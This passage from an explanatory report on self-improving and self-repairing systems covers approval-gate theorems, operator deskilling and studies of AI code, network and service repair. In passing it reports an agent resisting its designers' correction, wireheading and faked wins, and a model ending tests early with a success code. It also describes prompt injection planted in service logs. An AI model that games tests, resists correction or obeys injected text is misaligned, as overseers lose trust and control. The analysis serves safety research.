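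One example is an agent that earns reward by winning at chess through a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent types the command depends on how it values the future.

| Agent | Judges future outcomes by | Assumes future actions will follow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or future policy | Has an incentive to change its goals |
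| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Is indifferent, and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Makes only harmless changes |

Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step playing as it does now, worth 6 in total. After the change it would no longer care about winning and would earn only 0.1 per step, worth about 1 in total. The hedonistic agent expects 10 from the change, so it types the command. The ignorant agent expects 6 either way, because it assumes it will go on playing as before. The realistic agent compares 6 with 1 and leaves its utility function alone. The figures are invented, but the same reasoning underlies the general theorems.

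Hibbard had already argued, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent would keep its utility function if it modified itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that restriction and proved that every optimal realistic agent stays optimal by its original utility function, however it breaks ties. The theorem assumes that the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what its modifications do, and that neither its beliefs about the environment nor its utility function depends on which modifications it has made. The theorem covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to.

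The result doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. It also doesn't help if the original goal was wrong. The realistic agent will then resist its designers' attempts to correct it, and if they meant it to keep learning its goals, it may remove its own ability to learn. This is a serious drawback for an operator, because the property that prevents accidental changes to the goal also obstructs deliberate repair.

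### Limits on automatic approval

Self-improving AI systems usually use an automatic check, or gate, such as a test suite or a second model, to accept or reject each proposed version. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The theorem applies if the gate is a program that always reaches a decision and any program can be a candidate. The measure of quality must also depend only on what a program does and rank at least one possible behaviour above another.

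The proof constructs a candidate that runs the gate on itself. The candidate behaves as badly as the current version if the gate accepts it and better if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help, even if the gate is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on any candidate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes such a candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists.

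A gate can easily avoid one kind of error by accepting or rejecting everything. A Gödel machine's gate accepts only proven improvements, so it makes no false approvals if its axioms are sound. But Moser and colleagues showed that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. They also checked their main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

The impossibility disappears if the gate tests a limited number of candidates and scores only what each does within a time limit, because it can then run them all. A candidate that ran the gate on itself would run out of time. The gate now always measures the timed score correctly, but that score can rise while real performance falls.

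Suppose a program can solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to count, so its timed score is zero. A rewrite makes it solve one task quickly and give up on another, while the other eight stay slow. Its timed score rises to one, but it can now solve only nine tasks. After five such rewrites, its timed score is five, and it can solve only five tasks. Judged by the timed score, the gate was right to accept every rewrite, and nobody tried to cheat. Occasional retests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

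*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) examines gates that must let useful changes through while blocking dangerous ones. It proves that a gate that classifies changes as safe or unsafe cannot do both over an endless series of changes if the risk allowed at the nth change shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, with p above 1. The error budget of 5%/(k(k + 1)) described earlier shrinks this fast, with p = 2. If the allowed risk shrinks more slowly, the classifier can still provide some benefit, but over any practical period that benefit grows far more slowly than that of a gate that verifies each change.

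Self-modification can also damage a system's ability to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) assumed that training examples are independent and come from the same source as later cases. They proved that a self-modifying system can still learn reliably from any such source if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the models it can become. Capacity means the range of patterns a model can fit. Without a limit, a system could keep improving its fit to past cases until it had memorised them and learned nothing about new ones. Their safeguard therefore requires each change to improve results on separate validation data and keep the model's capacity under a cap.

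### From proofs to built systems

These theorems apply to a real system only to the extent that it meets their assumptions. Nobody has written complete axioms for a large language model and the computers and people around it, so a Gödel machine's guarantee isn't available for today's AI agents. The impossibility theorem also has limited application, because real systems test a finite number of candidates for a finite time. Moser and colleagues count automated research systems, in which one model proposes and runs experiments and another reviews them, among these bounded systems. The result about falling performance is therefore more relevant in practice, though its example was constructed to show that the problem is possible and doesn't show how often it occurs.

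The theorems also do not show whether people would make better gates. Moser and colleagues exclude any gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program guaranteed to return an answer, so their proof does not cover human reviewers. Schmidhuber doubted that people have much of an advantage, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans cannot do much either. A review board that relied on the timed score would approve all five rewrites in the example above, as the automatic gate did. To do better, it would have to check something the score left out, such as whether the program could still finish the slow tasks.

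## Experiments on people who supervise automation

A person has to know an automatic system well enough to recognise its mistakes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to erode that knowledge. Designers of process plants and aircraft automate the tasks they understand well and leave operators the rest, which is mostly watching the automatic controls and taking over when something unusual happens. Operators then handle only the rare and difficult cases, without the everyday practice that used to prepare them.

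### Skill, understanding and attention

Bainbridge made separate claims about manual skill, understanding and attention, and any one of them could be true without the others. When experienced operators change a setting in a plant, they make a few well-judged adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Novices overcorrect, and the process swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may perform like a novice. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

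Understanding fades too, because people most easily recall what they often use. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have run the process by hand. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing, which psychologists call situation awareness. In manual plants, some operators arrived up to half an hour before their shift to find this out. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without this knowledge.

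The claim about attention rests on older studies of vigilance, in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for a rare signal for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the signal instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, which operators are unlikely to do if the equipment has worked well for a long time. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, call this excessive trust "complacency" and associate it with highly reliable automation. Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot made up for a failing engine until the autopilot itself failed. The pilot had not noticed the problem, and the jet fell thousands of feet.

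Operators can also trust automation too little. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch to manual control. In one study she cites, computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

Attention can lapse within an hour, but skill may take months or years to fade. An afternoon-long experiment can therefore test attention and awareness but is of little use for studying the loss of skill.

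### Taking over after a failure

Strauch (2017) reports in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that operators in Wickens and Kessel's early experiments detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automatic one. Endsley and Kiris (1995) compared several levels of automation and linked poor takeovers to operators being "out of the loop", meaning they no longer took an active part in control. Their results favoured a medium level of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains that this level keeps the operator at least partly involved.

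Kaber and Endsley tested ten levels of automation on 30 students. Coloured boxes moved toward the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. The levels ranged from manual control to full automation and differed in whether the student or the computer monitored the screen, generated options, chose one and carried it out. In some of the ten-minute trials, the computer handed control back to the student three times, for a minute each time.

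The students dealt with more boxes when the computer helped carry out their decisions. They dealt with fewer when it also helped generate strategies, possibly because sharing that job overloaded them. More automation did not always improve even routine performance.

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two levels of automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise the result as a trade-off in which more automation improved performance while the automation worked but worsened it when the automation failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The 2014 meta-analysis used a rank correlation to measure it, which is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one,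 and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All the results except the one for workload were statistically significant. For Endsley and Kiris's experiment alone, the correlation was −0.84 both for awareness and for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis found no level of automation below which people got the benefits in routine operation without performing worse when the automation failed. This casts doubt on the simple advice to choose a medium level.

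The meta-analysis used ranks because few experiments reported effect sizes. It can show that performance after a breakdown tends to be worse with more automation, but not how much worse, so it cannot establish whether the gains during routine operation outweigh the losses after a breakdown.

The losses were greatest when automation selected actions as well as analysing information. In the control loop of a self-repairing system, this is the step from analysis to planning. An operator who receives only a diagnosis still has to work out what to do, which seems to preserve awareness. Among six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them measured that performance, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

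### Students and professionals

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) objects that only four of the 18 experiments included anyone other than students. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect of the level of automation. The evidence that professionals suffer from the trade-off therefore comes mostly from people who had learned a task a few hours earlier. *Novices as models of expert operators* defends using students to identify workload-related safety concerns in nuclear control rooms, but leaves automation for future research.

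Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for the trade-off among licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three levels of computer support. According to *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), more automation did not worsen the crews' performance during failures, and their situation awareness rose.

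Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computer support kept working and might well have helped the crews deal with the failure. In the awareness test, crews had to say which readings were important, not what their current values were. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings suggested more out-of-the-loop problems at higher levels of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

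The two sides may be describing different situations. If a server breaks and the repair software works, more automation probably helps the operator. The trade-off matters when the repair software is wrong or unavailable, and the nuclear experiment did not test that case.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, AI software can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor controls the instrument and decides what to remove. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is an observational study of how doctors in Poland performed without such software after using it regularly in their normal work for months. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma, a potentially precancerous growth, in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4%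 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had begun to rely too much on AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned that other factors might have influenced the findings. For example, if doctors began using AI more for some kinds of patients than for others, the patients they examined without it would differ from the earlier ones, making the two groups hard to compare.

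A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The trial was planned but not randomised, since every doctor went through the phases in the same order.

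| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the difference from their starting rate almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor had done each procedure, so it may not reflect lasting progress. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of roughly five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial therefore weakens the case for rapid deskilling but does not rule it out.

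Neither study shows what happens after years of use. The software only points things out, so it falls on the safer side of the boundary in the 2014 meta-analysis. A system that diagnosed and repaired a fault by itself would leave its supervisor with much less to practise.

### Routine gains and rare losses

Supporters of automation can accept that supervisors lose some skill and still think automation is worthwhile. Routine work happens every day, so a small improvement there can prevent more harm than a large loss in a rare emergency causes. In a Danish trial of 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. The trial was quasi-randomised, meaning that patients were not assigned fully at random. But a randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical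 practice*, found no significant improvement in adenoma detection.

Training can reduce the loss. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she recommended teaching general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She also expected the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, to require the greatest investment in training.

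Displays that show what automation is doing can help too, though perhaps not with every kind of automation. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that such displays had the expected benefits when the automation controlled individual components. A further experiment showed no such benefit with automation that carried out procedures. Self-repair software often carries out a series of steps, so it resembles the second kind.

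Operators working without automation also fail in emergencies. Serious faults are rare under manual control too, so operators get little practice in handling them. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time, but less effective under pressure. Some of the experiments she reviewed favour automation in difficult conditions. Ephrath and Young found that people did better with manual control when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots reported planning in more depth during aircraft emergencies when the autopilot was on, perhaps because it freed them to think.

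Whether automation helps overall depends on how often people have to take over and how much harm follows if they fail. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by 12.5 percentage points when it is running, as in the Danish trial, and reliance on it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as in the Polish study. A missed adenoma is about equally harmful in either case, so patients as a group benefit if the AI runs in more than about a third of procedures. If it is unavailable for only one procedure in a hundred, the loss of skill hardly matters. If the AI doesn't improve detection, any loss of skill leaves patients worse off.

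A mishandled emergency in a power plant or data centre can do far more damage than a routine mistake. The following figures are also invented for illustration. An operator makes a mistake in 2% of routine cases, and automation does so in 1%. In an emergency that the automation cannot handle, an operator in regular practice fails 20% of the time, and one who has mostly watched the automation fails 50%. Each mishandled emergency does as much harm as 100 routine mistakes.

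Over 10,000 cases, automation prevents 100 routine mistakes. But in each emergency, it raises the chance of a serious failure by 30 percentage points. Such a failure does as much harm as 100 routine mistakes, so each emergency adds the harm of 30 on average. Automation therefore reduces total harm if the 10,000 cases include three or fewer emergencies and increases it if they include four or more. With two emergencies, the net reduction is equivalent to 40 routine mistakes, and with five, the net increase is equivalent to 50.

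If training cuts the supervisor's failure rate from 50% to 30%, the automated system does worse than manual operators only when emergencies exceed ten per 10,000 cases. If a failed emergency is instead 1,000 times as harmful as a routine mistake, and nobody has had the extra training, that threshold drops to one in 30,000. The threshold is also lower if the emergencies are breakdowns of the automation itself, because manual operators would never have faced them. It is higher if the automation can handle some emergencies that a person could not.

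### Rare and very fast failures

The least certain number in that calculation is how often supervisors fail in a real emergency. It is hard to measure in the laboratory, where failures have to be common enough to study. Stanton, Price and Mistry ran two driving-simulator experiments, with 24 and 27 people, in which drivers had to intervene about every three minutes. The students in Kaber and Endsley's study had three takeovers in ten minutes. Someone who expects a failure at any moment is probably more alert than an operator who hasn't seen one for a year. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a conundrum in which greater reliability lowers operators' awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over.

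These experiments may understate lapses of attention. They may also overstate how badly professionals would cope, since students lack the years of experience that might help an operator recover. These errors would run in opposite directions, so correcting the laboratory figures for a real control room requires data from people who work in one.

A one-minute takeover in a simple task also cannot show how an operator would diagnose an unfamiliar fault in a large system, or whether anyone could respond to a fault that does its damage in seconds. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, well-rehearsed actions may give the operator more time. If the failure takes only a few seconds, even a fully practised operator would be too late, so the response has to be automatic.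 Bainbridge advised against building the process at all if no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

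## Tests of automatic repair of software and running services

Automatic repairers are easier to test than operators, because researchers can give a program the same fault hundreds of times without earlier attempts affecting later ones. Judging the result is harder than running the test, especially when the repair is a code patch. Researchers can check whether a restarted server answers requests, but a patch can remove the symptom they were watching and leave the fault in place.

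### How a program repairs code

Most repair programs locate the lines most likely to contain the fault, generate a change, and run the tests. They keep the change if every test passes, and otherwise discard it and try another. Older programs deleted lines or copied them from elsewhere in the code, while newer ones use a language model to write the change.

The short function below should return the number of days in February. The % sign gives the remainder of a division.

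```
def february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so February had 29 days in 2000 but 28 in 1900. Suppose the function's programmers have three tests, in which the correct answers are 28 days for 2023, 29 for 2024 and 28 for 1900. The function passes the first two and fails the third.

To find the fault, a repair program can compare which lines each test runs. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Astragalus*, give each line a suspicion score of

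f / √((f + p) × F),

where f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line, and F is the total number of failing tests. One failing and one passing test run "return 29", so it scores 0.71. The condition above it scores 0.58 because all three tests run it. "return 28" scores 0, since the failing test never reaches it. The highest score goes to the line just after the fault.

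The repair program might first change 29 to 28. The test for 2024 then fails, so the program rejects the change. Next it might add "and year != 1900" to the condition. All three tests now pass and the program accepts the patch, which will be wrong in 2100. This is a plausible patch, meaning one that passes the available tests whether or not it is correct. Adding "and year % 100 != 0" instead looks more sensible and also passes, but it gets 2000 wrong. If the tests included 2000, the program would reject this patch but still accept the one that only excludes 1900.

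Researchers call this problem overfitting, and it is as old as automatic repair. *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis of SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems that developers use to test AI models. In that analysis, 31% of the patches that passed did so because the tests were weak. The paper also cites a model that learned during training to end the program with a success code before any tests ran. Early success rates were also low. Google's first system for patching crashes with a language model fixed 15% of them, according to Meta (2025). These results come from older models, so they are more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting current performance.

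### How often people's repairs go wrong

Programmers also write bad patches. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 7% of all repairs contain a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. This is the probability b in the earlier model of repairs that add faults. In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) looked for patterns in such mistakes and the human reasons behind them. Their cases came from Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system that had been in development for 12 years, so even mature and widely used software receives fixes that break something.

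A more recent study allows a closer comparison because it ran the same tests on human and AI patches. In *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) collected 46 real flaws from six web applications. Each flaw let users see or change something they had no right to. For each flaw, one test attempted the attack and another checked whether legitimate users could still do their work. Five of the 46 official patches failed at least one test.

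Two of the five were for OpenEMR, a medical records system. Both stopped the attack they were written for but also blocked legitimate use. In 2022 the developers fixed a flaw that let patients open other people's appointments. The new code searched the patient's own list for the requested appointment and noted its position. Positions start at 0, which the programming language treats as "false", so the code counted the first appointment in the list as missing and refused to open it. The defect stayed in the official patch for almost two years. In 2023 the developers restricted access to prescriptions but checked for the permission under the wrong name, which locked out doctors. A user reported the problem about two months later, and the developers corrected it the next day.

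If the other 41 patches were sound, the human success rate was 89%. That rate covers only finished patches that the maintainers had decided to release, and programmers' first attempts would presumably do worse. It also leaves out flaws that nobody has repaired. Liu and colleagues cite a May 2026 Anthropic report on a project that used AI to find serious vulnerabilities. The project's researchers had told maintainers about 530 of them, and the maintainers had patched 75. An automatic repairer with a lower success rate could still fix more vulnerabilities if people can't keep up.

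### The 1Password study

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a much harder test. The company, which sells a password manager, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in Linux, Chrome and other software. Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, with varying instructions and tool settings. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix, leaving 6,080.

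| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability without other harm | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit it | 49.3% |
| Fixed it but added a new vulnerability | 2.3% |
| Left it open and added a new vulnerability | 2.2% |

The last three rows, with figures from TechRadar's *Shock horror*, make up the 53.9% of patches that, according to 1Password, failed to fix the vulnerability, added a new one, or both. Nearly all of these patches were incomplete repairs. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that the models often focused on the attack they had been shown and missed similar code that an attacker could reach another way.

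More than a third of the patches that did fix the vulnerability were fragile. For example, a flaw in the Spring AI software let an attacker's text reach a component that would run it as code. Both models often disabled certain characters in the text, which stopped the known attack but left the dangerous component in place, so differently written text might still have got through. A proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted version.

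About a quarter of the patches added a defect, if wrongly changed behaviour counts as one. That is well above Jones's 7% average and close to the figure for the worst-structured programs. The two numbers are only roughly comparable, because Jones estimated defects in repairs of every kind, while 1Password chose difficult ones.

With carefully checked information about the vulnerability and how to fix it, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the information about the cause or the fix was incorrect. Underhill also reports "fix success", a measure that seems to be less strict, which was 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with incorrect guidance. The models often kept following incorrect guidance even when the results of running the code contradicted it. An operator who gives a repair agent a mistaken diagnosis may therefore get a worse repair than one who gives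 it no guidance.

1Password chose vulnerabilities whose complete fixes required changes in several files, functions or code paths. It also wanted them too recent for the models to have learned the fixes in training. Both choices make the test more informative about hard new vulnerabilities, but the 26% figure does not apply to ordinary bugs. Success also varied widely among the six.

The study had no matched group of programmers working on the same vulnerabilities with the same information. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post about the study, makes this objection and also criticizes the grading. According to the post, the two models graded the patches themselves, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux vulnerability, the official fix used as the answer key contained an error that the maintainers corrected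 in their next change. By the post's count, 248 AI patches reproduced the error, and the graders caught 24 of them.

These criticisms make the exact percentages less reliable, but they don't make the models look better. If the graders missed defects, the true share of clean patches was probably below 26%. The Linux error shows that the human fix was also faulty at first. The post found a second faulty human fix in another project and put the maintainers' record at zero out of two, but two fixes are far too few to estimate a human failure rate.

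1Password later acknowledged a different criticism, that its constraints might have held the models back. It had used default tool settings, limited the cost and sometimes supplied wrong information to imitate the conditions developers might face. Anthropic advised running patches as well as reading them to check them, and keeping experts as the final reviewers. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the study did not include newer models with stronger security skills, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The results are best read as a record of what two mid-2026 models did with hard problems and imperfect instructions.

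### Why other tests give different answers

Liu and colleagues got far better results from the same two models on their 46 access-control flaws. They tested eight models and two commercial coding agents three times on each flaw.

| Repairer | Repairs that passed both tests |
|---|---|
| Eight models, one response each | 37.7% on average |
| The same models with two simple aids | 66.0% on average |
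| Claude Opus 4.8 with the aids | 75.4% |
| Claude Code, an agent using Opus 4.8 | 79.0% |
| Official human patches | 89% |

One aid reported when the model's patch did not fit the existing code and allowed up to five retries. The other let the model browse the project and request files. Neither showed whether the patch had stopped the attack. Opus 4.8 went from 30.4% to 75.4% with this help, which means that badly formatted patches and missing context caused much of its original failure. A test that allows a model only one response can therefore greatly underestimate a repair system built around that model.

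The gap between 79% and 26% has several likely causes. Liu and colleagues gave the models accurate descriptions of the flaws, while some of 1Password's instructions were deliberately wrong. Many access-control flaws can be fixed by adding one missing check. Several of the flaws date from 2022 and 2023, so the models might have learned the official patches in training, although they had no internet access. The standard of success also differed. Two tests per flaw can miss a patch that blocks the known attack but leaves a similar one open, the most common failure in the 1Password study.

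Even so, some AI patches were better than the official ones. In 2023, the maintainers of Apache InLong, a data-transfer system, fixed a flaw that let users delete other people's data sources. Many of the AI patches for this flaw also protected a second deletion command that the maintainers had overlooked. More than three years later, the researchers confirmed that this command was still vulnerable and reported it. The maintainers fixed it in June 2026.

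An earlier, much larger study compared AI and human patches, but only for new security flaws. In *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?*, Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) compared developers' solutions to about 21,000 SWE-bench problems with patches from Llama 3.3, an older model. They scanned both for insecure code with three programs and counted a vulnerability only if at least two reported it. Llama introduced 185 vulnerabilities, about one per 115 problems, while the developers introduced 20, about one per 1,060.

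The researchers gave Llama an advantage by supplying the exact files that the developers had changed. But the comparison also favoured the developers, because their patches were the final versions that projects had accepted, while Llama's were unreviewed. The scanners detect only known patterns of insecure code, not whether a patch solves the problem.

Sajadi and colleagues also examined three AI agents on a subset of 2,294 problems. Two of them introduced only two or three vulnerabilities each. The third, OpenHands, could run commands and create files freely, and it introduced 195. Excluding test files and scripts for reproducing the bugs left 148. These all came from 15 problems, and 124 of them came from just three. OpenHands' average number of vulnerabilities per problem is therefore misleading, because it introduced none on most problems and many on a few. One of its patches was more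 than 500,000 lines long. Limiting patch size would probably have prevented the worst cases.

Neither study assigned people and machines to the same task under the same conditions. Biolo and colleagues have designed an experiment that comes closer, although it compares programmers working alone with programmers who have an AI assistant. Participants repairing a security flaw can run a visible set of tests as often as they like, and a hidden set then checks whether the patch resists other forms of the attack. In a pilot, eight doctoral students each repaired two flaws by hand and two with help from an older model, gpt-4o-mini.

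Eight of 16 patches written with the assistant were secure, compared with 7 of 16 written without it. Two of the unaided patches passed the visible tests but left the program insecure, while none of the assisted ones did. These differences are too small to be statistically significant. The main study will need about 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect. Several students said that changing a single line was sometimes enough to pass the visible tests, so people, like automatic repair tools, can also be tempted to write patches that pass the tests without fixing the flaw.

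### Repairing network configurations

Network engineers can check a repair more thoroughly than most programmers can, because a simulator can calculate the path that traffic to each destination will take. The simulator uses the configuration of each router or switch, which is a set of rules about which routes to accept and pass on. At the large cloud provider that Gu and colleagues studied, the simulator can calculate these paths for 2,000 devices within five seconds.

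Configuration errors caused 35.4% of the provider's network incidents over five years. Automatic checks usually finish within three minutes, but operators needed more than ten minutes to locate and repair the fault in 45.8% of incidents, and in the worst case they took five hours. Astragalus automates that work. It ranks the suspicious rules with the formula given earlier, then deletes them, alters them or inserts new ones, drawing on the configurations of devices that do the same job. It tests each change in the simulator. If a change reduces the number of errors, Astragalus builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back and tries another.

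Gu and colleagues planted 1,500 errors of 15 types in a copy of the configurations of 83 real devices. Astragalus repaired 97.5% of them in an average of 6.9 seconds. Most of the errors it failed to repair involved rules that existed nowhere else in the reduced network, so it had nothing to copy. Astragalus also found valid repairs for seven recent problems in the provider's production network, each in less than six minutes.

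A valid repair restored the traffic paths but did not always correct the original mistake. In small artificial networks, Astragalus repaired every planted error, but its change was in the same place as the error in only 58% of cases where devices had lost contact and 44% of cases where traffic took the wrong path. About two thirds of its repairs on the artificial networks removed something, although only four of the 15 types of error were unwanted additions.

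In one of the seven production cases, engineers had added two switches and mistakenly given their routes a label reserved for other devices, so neighbouring switches kept changing which route they used. Astragalus left the wrong label in place and changed the rules on two neighbours so that the label no longer had this effect. This made the network stable, but a device added later could still respond to the label in the same way. Gu and colleagues say that the repair would help an engineer find the real cause, but caution against treating it as permanent.

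This suits an arrangement where the tool restores service and an engineer looks for the cause afterwards. The time saved could be large, but the comparison with operators is rough. The operators' times cover the provider's incidents in general, while the tool's times come from seven selected cases and exclude the time an operator needs to review the proposed change. The method also depends on the simulator behaving like the real equipment and on someone specifying the correct paths.

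### Repairing a service while it runs

A wrong action on a live service affects its users immediately, unlike a faulty patch in a test environment. Aribe and Oracion (2026), in *When web apps heal themselves*, tested a web application that monitors itself and can restart components, return to an earlier version or apply a prepared correction. They caused 20 kinds of failure on a single server, including crashes, memory leaks and lost database connections, and repeated each one five times.

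The system recovered in 93.2% of cases. Recovery took 3.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.0 seconds when done manually. The system recovered from all crashes and from 89% of failures that needed a code correction.

The manual time seems to be for an operator who is already at the keyboard and knows what to do. Aribe and Oracion measured it from the moment the fault was detected, and nine seconds is hardly enough to read an alarm and log in. The software's speed advantage would therefore be much larger in ordinary service. Its success rate there would probably be lower, because its diagnostic models had learned from records of 20 fault scenarios, the same number as in the test. The experiment measured recovery from familiar faults on one machine, with no other servers that a bad repair could disrupt.

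The system also missed about 10% of faults, and about one in eleven of its alarms was false. The researchers' formula implies that the 93.2% is a share of all faults, which would make coverage about 93%. If it is a share of only the faults the system noticed, coverage was about 84%. In the earlier reliability calculations, a difference of that size could determine whether another spare helped or did harm.

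A repairer can tolerate more mistakes if it can undo them. Suppose a hypothetical agent chooses the right action 60% of the time. If it gets one attempt and can't reverse it, 40% of incidents end with the wrong action in place. Suppose instead that it checks the service after each action, rolls back if the check fails, and makes up to three attempts. If the check catches four out of five wrong actions and the attempts are independent, the agent repairs about 85% of incidents, gives up and calls an operator in about 3%, and accepts a wrong repair that passed the check in about 11%.

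Rollback has removed most of the failures, and those that remain are mostly plausible repairs, which are wrong but pass the check. More attempts would hardly help, since each one could produce another wrong action that passes the check. With a perfect check, three attempts would repair 94% and leave 6% for the operator. Assuming that the attempts are independent is also optimistic, because an agent that has misread the problem may make the same mistake each time. Rolling back would then protect the service but not lead to a repair.

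Some actions cannot be undone. Restoring an old configuration doesn't recall a sent email or recover data that the agent deleted without a backup. Trying such actions on a copy first is safer, as Astragalus does with its simulator and the PILOT system does with dry runs. Undoing actions also helps little when the agent's plan is wrong, as it was in many of the failed runs described earlier.

An attacker can also mislead a repair agent through a service's logs, which record text that outsiders supply, such as user names, web addresses and the contents of failed requests. If that text contains a false explanation or an instruction, a language model may act on it. Engineers should treat logs as untrusted input. They can restrict the agent to a short list of permitted actions, require approval for anything destructive, and check a diagnosis against measurements that an outsider can't write. The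 1Password results support this caution, since the models often followed a wrong explanation even when their own tests contradicted it.

### Teams of agents

Adding agents to check the first one can make a system less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents running the same model. In one task, single agents and teams both had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmer agents each did one.

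The instructions told the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which no program could do. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the first goal. Even if all 27 had sepsis, treating them and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

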